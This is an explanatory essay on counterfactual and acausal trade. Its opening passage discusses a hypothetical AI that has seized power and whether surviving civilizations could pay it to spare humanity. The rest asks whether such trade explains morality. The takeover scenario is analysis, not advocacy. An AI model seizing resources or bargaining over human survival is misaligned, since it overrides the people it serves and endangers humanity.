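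This has the same structure as the paperclips and staples problem. In one world, an AI gives up a planet it could have used, and in another, people give planets to an AI that never took power there. Both sides can gain, because many people care far more about saving Earth than about having a few extra planets, while an AI that wants as many planets as possible would rather have ten than one. Matolcsi accepted that the trade would be a bad deal for a total utilitarian, who wants the greatest sum of good across all worlds.

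Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, extended the idea to an insurance pool. Civilizations that can't yet tell whether they will survive would all adopt a policy of paying for the others if they do. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, summed up the proposal with some illustrative numbers. Suppose that each survivor pays one millionth of its resources, that one civilization in a thousand survives, and that a further factor of a thousand goes on distance, transaction costs and outbidding rivals. Then the share left to spend on each doomed civilization is

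1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,000,000,

or one trillionth of a universe. Elsewhere in the debate, Soares treated a universe as worth about 2⁷⁵ stars, which makes a trillionth of it worth nearly 40 billion stars. That is plenty to pay for one planet.

However, sparing people might also slow an AI down. Matolcsi cited a calculation by Toby Ord that about one part in five billion of the reachable universe becomes unreachable every year. A one-year delay would therefore make the AI lose 200 times as much as the pool could offer. To make up for that loss, survivors would have to give up about one part in 5,000 instead of one in a million. Whether the insurance works may depend more on how long the AI would have to wait than on decision theory.

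Soares mostly disputed how much would be offered. He agreed that a competent civilization might give up resources to rescue less fortunate versions of itself, even without an earlier commitment. But he suspected that failures would be highly correlated, because whatever makes the problem too hard for one civilization probably makes it too hard for others like it. Greenblatt replied that even in bad cases more than one in a thousand similar civilizations should survive, and that this would be enough.

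Soares also pointed out a trade-off. The survivors most like us would care about us most, but very few of them will exist if we fail. More distant survivors are more common, but they have many more lost civilizations to think about. This complicates counterfactual trade, because the partners people find most salient are those who most resemble them, and those partners are especially likely to need rescuing too.

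Soares also objects that the survivors would have to outbid everyone else who wanted something from the AI, and that well-meaning aliens might buy the wrong thing. For example, they might give each human freedom and a budget of wishes in a way that many humans would not survive.

Greenblatt argued that everyone would want to join the pool before thinking hard enough to learn how competent their civilization was. Soares answered that people don't pool their cancer risk with a lifelong smoker who has a tumour "the size of a grapefruit" in his throat. Greenblatt replied that you might well have joined a pool with him at age ten, before he started smoking.

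That is a good answer if civilizations can set aside what they have since learned. Soares doubted that they should, and compared the insurance to a contract that becomes void if you read the fine print. He thought an agent should ignore a fact only when it gains more by ignoring the fact than by using it. Ignoring a late digit of pi might do little harm, but a civilization's competence affects how well it reasons about everything, including whether to accept the offer.

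The LessWrong user JamesFaville thought this misidentified who would make the deal. Humans today can't rescue anyone in another world, so the party giving up resources would be a future AI acting for a surviving civilization. The AI's reasoning need not depend on how competent its makers were, so it could set that fact aside much as it could set aside a digit of pi.

JamesFaville also argued that trading with nonexistent agents is normal. An agent that considers everyone who might have existed has more partners to choose from, and those who fear ending up with nothing may offer very good terms. It will waste resources on some partners who don't exist, so the terms have to make up for that, as Omega's $10,000 does. JamesFaville guessed that an insurance trade would have a 30 percent chance of saving humanity if humanity could not substantially survive in some way that took fewer resources.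 All this assumes that the AI reasons updatelessly. An AI that counts profit as Armstrong does would find out which partners exist and give nothing to the others.

Survivors might also lose interest in the trade simply because they were safe and no longer saw the point. Matolcsi feared this and wanted to promise now to honor the trade later. Wei Dai compared the promise to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, which the adult would just ignore. Matolcsi thought an adult would probably keep such a vow if it took only a hundred-millionth of the fortune. Wei Dai doubted that future people would feel they owed their past selves even that much.

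Matolcsi and Soares also disagreed about how much the rescue depends on what humans decide. Matolcsi thought that humans deciding to pay if they survive would be evidence that others would pay too, which would make humans partly responsible for their own rescue. Soares compared this to a child who watches a fireman carry a woman out of a burning building and decides to do the same when grown up. The child's decision has almost no effect on whether the fireman goes in.

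After a private discussion with Matolcsi, Soares conceded that a non-negligible share of aliens might rescue others because a deal required it. But he still expected the whims of aliens to matter a lot, and noted that people who say they would rescue doomed aliens don't usually require that the aliens would have done the same for them. Without that condition, the rescue wouldn't depend on what the aliens would have done. It would be a kindness, and it would extend to civilizations that had never considered rescuing anyone else.

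## Could such trade explain morality?

Cotton-Barratt suggested that counterfactual trade could explain some familiar moral principles, even though people who would rescue a stranger rarely ask first whether the stranger would have rescued them. Cotton-Barratt also speculated, more wildly, that enough of this trade might lead many different agents to the same morality.

### The golden rule

The golden rule, "Treat others as you would like them to treat you", is roughly what you would reach by trading with the other person in a scenario where your positions are swapped. A, whose cellar is dry, gives the help A would want if it were flooded, and B' does the same. Cotton-Barratt claimed only that the golden rule could have come from such trade, not that it did, and was unsure whether the distinction mattered.

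Trade and the golden rule agree fully only if dependence is complete and A cares about A' as much as about A. The condition d × w × b > c then means that A should help whenever B gains more than A loses. If dependence is only 0.5, B has to gain more than twice what A loses. The golden rule doesn't raise the threshold in this way, and it applies whatever the other person would have done. According to *The Possibility of Evolution and Morality*, the philosopher Derek Parfit read it as a call for "unconditional altruism". Herbert Gintis and others argue that evolution would replace unconditional altruists with people who benefit only those they believe follow the norms of cooperation. Counterfactual trade is closer to this second policy, because A has no reason to trade with someone whose counterpart would do nothing for A'.

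Gary Drescher had already arrived at the golden rule through a different argument. His book *Good and Real* starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma and tries to derive ethics from enlightened self-interest, according to Tom Clark's 2006 review. Drescher gave a short version of the argument in a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*. It begins with two players who both cooperate because each expects the other to reason the same way.

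Drescher then dropped the assumption that the person you help is the person who helps you. Your decision to help one person may mirror a different person's decision to help you. This can hold even if your benefactor never learns what you did, and even if they have already helped you by the time you choose.

The benefactors in this argument are real people, so it avoids Lumifer's complaint about trading with figments of the imagination. But Drescher admitted that it requires everyone to be perfectly rational and to know that everyone else is too, and knew of no satisfactory account of how much of it holds for ordinary people. Cotton-Barratt's version requires less reasoning, since almost anyone can imagine swapping places with a neighbour, but it requires A to care about A'.

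### When the swap is hard to imagine

Some people are hard to imagine in each other's places. In a comment on Cotton-Barratt's post, the LessWrong user gjm gave the example of a white slaveowner in the early nineteenth-century United States wondering how to treat his slaves. In a world much like his own, he could not be the slave and his slave the owner, because the institutions that gave them those positions were deliberately biased. Swapping them would require changing so much that neither would be recognizably the same person.

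Cotton-Barratt agreed that the swap was poorly specified and replied that people will trade less when a scenario is harder to imagine. He added that the swap doesn't have to be symmetric, so the owner could trade with a scenario in which the slave has power over him in some other way.

The first reply still allows a lot of mistreatment. If the owner puts d × w at 0.01, he has reason to hold back only from treatment that harms the slave more than 100 times as much as it benefits the owner.

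Scott Alexander had reached the same figure a few months earlier, in Slate Star Codex's *Cooperation Un-Veiled* (2014). He imagined a hundred men, numbered by strength, who meet in random pairs. The stronger man in each pair can oppress the weaker without risk. Mr. 99 is the stronger man in 99 meetings out of 100, so he has no interest in banning all oppression. He would agree to ban oppression that hurts the victim more than 100 times as much as it helps the oppressor, because his one loss would then outweigh his 99 gains. Nearly everyone would support that weak rule, but only Mr. 1 would agree to ban all oppression.

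Even the weak rule then fails. Mr. 100 has nobody to fear, so he won't sign. Mr. 99 wanted protection only from Mr. 100, so he has no reason to sign either, and the same goes for Mr. 98 and so on down to Mr. 2. Alexander called this a stupid result and thought some kind of superrational reasoning ought to prevent it, but he didn't know what kind.

Counterfactual trade might supply that reasoning. Mr. 100's partner would be the man who would have been strongest had things gone differently, so Mr. 100 would have a reason to sign even though nobody can hurt him. But in a society where the same people always stay strongest, he would find that scenario hard to take seriously. He might then agree to nothing stronger than Mr. 99's rule, which would protect the weakest only from cruelty that barely benefits the strong.

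Cotton-Barratt's second reply helps a little. A slaveowner may find it easy to picture a revolt or a shipwreck that leaves him at his slave's mercy, and how the slave treats him then could depend heavily on how he had treated the slave. But if the owner thinks a revolt is a real possibility, treating the slave well is just prudence about his own future.

None of this counts against trade as an explanation of how people have behaved. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Golden Rule* describes how traditional societies took the "others" in the rule to mean relevant others, such as people of the same class, gender or occupation, or members of the extended family. A rule that grew out of imagined swaps would probably have had similar limits. But this does count against trade as a justification of morality, because a slave's claim to freedom is no weaker when the owner can't imagine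 being a slave.

### Neighbours and strangers

People also tend to feel less obliged to help others the further away they are, socially or geographically. Cotton-Barratt thought counterfactual trade could explain this too. Swaps within your own community are more salient to both sides than swaps with someone from a very different one, so you can be more confident that the trade will happen.

Suppose that dependence is 0.6 for a neighbour and 0.1 for a stranger. With the earlier values of w = 1, b = 5 and c = 1, trade makes helping the neighbour worth 0.6 × 5 = 3 to A, well above the 1 that A loses by helping. Helping the stranger is worth only 0.5, which is less than A loses. A would help a stranger only if the stranger gained more than ten times what A lost, compared with about 1.7 times for the neighbour. This fits the common view that you should pull a drowning stranger out of a pond but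 don't have to help a stranger move house.

The weight w probably falls with distance as well. If A had lived next door, A' would be almost the same person as A. If A had been born in the stranger's country, A' would have a different language, upbringing and set of friends, and A might care about A' only half as much. The stranger would then have to gain more than twenty times what A would lose.

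But several other explanations predict the same pattern. Evolution may have disposed us to help our relatives, who share our genes and have usually lived nearby. According to Robert Trivers's theory of reciprocal altruism, we help people who are likely to repay us, and a neighbour has more chances to do so than a stranger. Or we may just feel more empathy for people we know. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that in a small group, others notice when you fail to return a favour and put pressure on you. It also argues that you can follow the golden rule by sticking to your society's conventions about reciprocity, without imagining yourself in someone else's place.

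Cooperation based on similar reasoning could have evolved too. Caspar Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, imagined a planet where near-copies of the same agents keep meeting in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents who cooperate with their near-copies do better than agents who always defect, and leave more descendants. Earth is a bit like that planet. But evolution could also have hard-wired creatures to help others like themselves without any reasoning. Most people don't seem to reason acausally, so Oesterheld concluded that such reasoning has probably mattered little on Earth, where people usually meet repeatedly and can reward or punish each other.

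### How could anyone tell?

Cotton-Barratt thought this might be testable but had not worked out the details. Social changes can make some scenarios easier to imagine, and if people engage in counterfactual trade, they should then trade more with the people in those scenarios.

No experiment can settle whether this sort of trade is rational, because the dispute is about what would have happened if you had chosen differently. As Oesterheld explains, if you cooperate with an exact copy of yourself and win money, a causal reasoner will reply that the copy would have cooperated anyway, so you would have won more by defecting. Experiments can help to answer the separate question of whether people behave like traders.

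A change in salience alone would be poor evidence of trade. If a flood makes it easier for people to imagine swapping places with refugees, it probably also makes them feel sorrier for refugees. A better experiment would vary whether the other person's generosity depends on one's own. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two anonymous strangers gets some money, which the winner can share. The two never meet again, so neither repayment nor reputation can affect the choice. Before deciding, the winner learns what the loser had committed to do after winning. Some losers would have shared with anyone, while others would have shared only with a person who would do the same. A winner who is trading should be more generous to the conditional sharers, because the unconditional ones would have shared anyway. A winner moved by empathy or admiration should be at least as generous to the unconditional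 sharers.

Some existing experiments are related, though they were not designed to separate these explanations. *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments with 6,261 participants. Some participants first considered a dilemma from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which of the people affected they would be, and then made a choice with the veil removed. The dilemmas included a medical case, a policy on self-driving cars, and a real donation to a more or less effective charity. Participants who had done the veil exercise were more likely to favour the greater good.

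So imagining yourself in other people's positions can change what you do once you know your own. Huang and colleagues also ruled out ordinary perspective-taking as the explanation, which makes plain empathy less likely as the cause. But the result isn't evidence of trade either. Nobody in the dilemmas offered anything in return, and the researchers attributed the effect to impartial thinking. If vividly imagining someone else's position were enough to start a trade, ordinary perspective-taking might have worked too.

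An older experiment on the Prisoner's Dilemma gives more evidence about dependence. Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky sometimes told players their opponent's choice before the players made their own. Oesterheld reports that 97 percent of players defected when they knew the opponent had defected, and 84 percent when they knew the opponent had cooperated, but only 63 percent when they didn't know the opponent's choice.

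A causal reasoner would defect in all three cases. Gratitude would, if anything, make people cooperate most with an opponent who had already cooperated. But players who treat their own choice as evidence about the opponent's have a reason to cooperate only while they don't know the opponent's move. Oesterheld thought the figures gave some support to the idea that players reason this way, though the standard explanation is that they were being irrational.

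The result is less encouraging for counterfactual trade. Most of the players who might have been reasoning acausally stopped cooperating once they knew what they would get from the other side. A neighbour with a dry cellar similarly knows that they don't need help. To help others for the sake of a trade, they would have to cooperate without the usual reason to do so, and only 16 percent of players cooperated even after hearing that their opponent had.

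Douglas Hofstadter was similarly disappointed when he tried a version of the game on twenty friends and colleagues, and fourteen defected. Of those who cooperated, Charles Brenner didn't want to appear in an international journal as a defector, and Daniel Dennett said he would rather be the person who bought the Brooklyn Bridge than the one who sold it. These are reasons to be decent, or at least to look decent, but neither depends much on predicting what the other players would do.

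### One morality for everyone?

Cotton-Barratt's boldest suggestion was that trade could make people's interests converge. Each trade gives you a reason to serve somebody else's goals as well as your own. With one partner your own goals still dominate, but with a million they become a tiny part of what you pursue. The same is true of everybody else, so you might all act on something like an average of everyone's interests, much as Armstrong's pre-existence deals would give all agents one joint goal. Oesterheld similarly concluded that agents cooperating across a multiverse gain most if they all pursue the same weighted sum of their goals.

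Such convergence is hard to reconcile with the explanation that people neglect strangers because trades with distant people are hard to imagine. It requires people to trade with a vast range of others, most of whom they will never think of. If people trade mainly with those who come readily to mind, each community will approach its own average, and a herder in Mongolia and a banker in Zurich could end up with quite different moralities.

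If people did manage to trade that widely, the result would look a bit like the agreement John Rawls imagined behind the veil of ignorance, or like the economist John Harsanyi's version, in which you assume an equal chance of being anyone. It would also resemble preference utilitarianism, the view that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. It would differ from these views mainly in who counts and how much they count.

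| Approach | Whose interests count | How much they count |
|---|---|---|
| Rawls's veil | Everyone in the society | Usually read as favouring the worst off |
| Harsanyi's veil | Everyone in the society | Equally |
| Preference utilitarianism | All beings with preferences | Equally, for preferences of equal strength |
| Counterfactual trade | Those who would trade, and anyone they care about | More for those with more power |

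Power matters in a trade because a powerful partner can do more for you. Suppose a policy gives each of ten strong people a benefit of 3 and each of ninety weak people a loss of 1. The total gain is 30 and the total loss is 90, so a preference utilitarian would reject it. But if the traders give each strong person more than three times as much weight as each weak one, they will accept it. Oesterheld acknowledged that a billionaire's interests would get orders of magnitude more weight than a beggar's, and that most people would think this unethical.

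### Those who can't trade

Infants and animals can't take part in trades of this kind. An infant might still be represented, because an adult can imagine having been born later and needing help from the person this infant will become. But we can't tell much about that person's character, so dependence is likely to be low. The case for representing a cow is much weaker. A version of the cow that could picture our world and reward us for how we act in it would hardly be the same cow, so gjm's objection applies fully.

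Oesterheld makes a similar point about adults who reject acausal reasoning. In a survey of professional philosophers, about 30 percent favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and about 20 percent favoured taking one. A strict trader would have little reason to care about the philosophers who take both boxes, but few of us think they matter less.

Cotton-Barratt replied that a utilitarian who starts trading will put less effort than before into helping those who can't trade, but the utilitarian's partners will put in more, because they now give some weight to the utilitarian's goals.

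In a simple example, a hundred traders each live in a different scenario and have 10 units of effort to spend. Only one of them cares about animals, and she spends all 10 units on the animals around her. If all the traders then adopt the average of their goals, each spends 0.1 units on animals. The total is still 10, and it could do more good if some traders can do more for animals with each unit than she could. But the animals around her get 0.1 units instead of 10, while the other 9.9 go to animals in the other ninety-nine scenarios.

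Real animals benefit if those scenarios are real parts of a multiverse, but if the scenarios are imaginary, almost all the help goes to animals that don't exist. The rule-of-thumb version of the trade could make up for this only if actual people who didn't previously care about animals began to help them. Cotton-Barratt's answer therefore depends heavily on the multiverse being real. It also depends on some traders caring about animals for reasons unrelated to trade.

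### Would this be moral realism?

Cotton-Barratt wasn't sure whether to call the result moral realism, which is usually the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. The average would be "real" only in the sense that no single agent could shift it by more than a tiny amount. The price of wheat is real in the same sense, since one farmer can barely change it, but it would be different if enough people wanted something else.

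An agent can also decline to trade without making any obvious mistake. Alexander's King knows that he is King and wants to keep oppressing people. If he cares nothing for the man he would have been as a peasant, then w = 0 and he has no reason to trade. *Morals From Rationality Alone?* finds a similar weakness in attempts to justify moral principles purely by showing that they serve each person's own ends, and concludes that this kind of rationality offers too little to justify them. Oesterheld compares acausal cooperation to an egoist in sixteenth-century Spain who behaves like a devout Catholic to avoid punishment, and so serves the goals she already had without discovering that Catholicism is true.

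Andrew Critch's "Acausal normalcy" (2023) offers a different route to shared morality. Critch thought that separate civilizations would do better to work out which norms most of them could accept than to make trades one at a time. Likely candidates are norms about respecting boundaries, such as asking for consent before entering someone's home. This partly avoids the salience problem, because you don't have to imagine a particular stranger to see that strangers would probably want you to ask first.

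Critch didn't think these norms were compelling enough to make everyone obey them, and pointed out that humans often treat each other badly despite having them. It's also unclear whether our own norms would be typical. One commenter imagined that most civilizations might hate logarithmic spirals for some reason unknown to us, in which case there would be a norm against them that no human moral philosopher has thought of. The same commenter doubted that powerful agents would have much reason to be nice to those who pose no threat to them, and suggested that humans might not be advanced enough for their interests to count.
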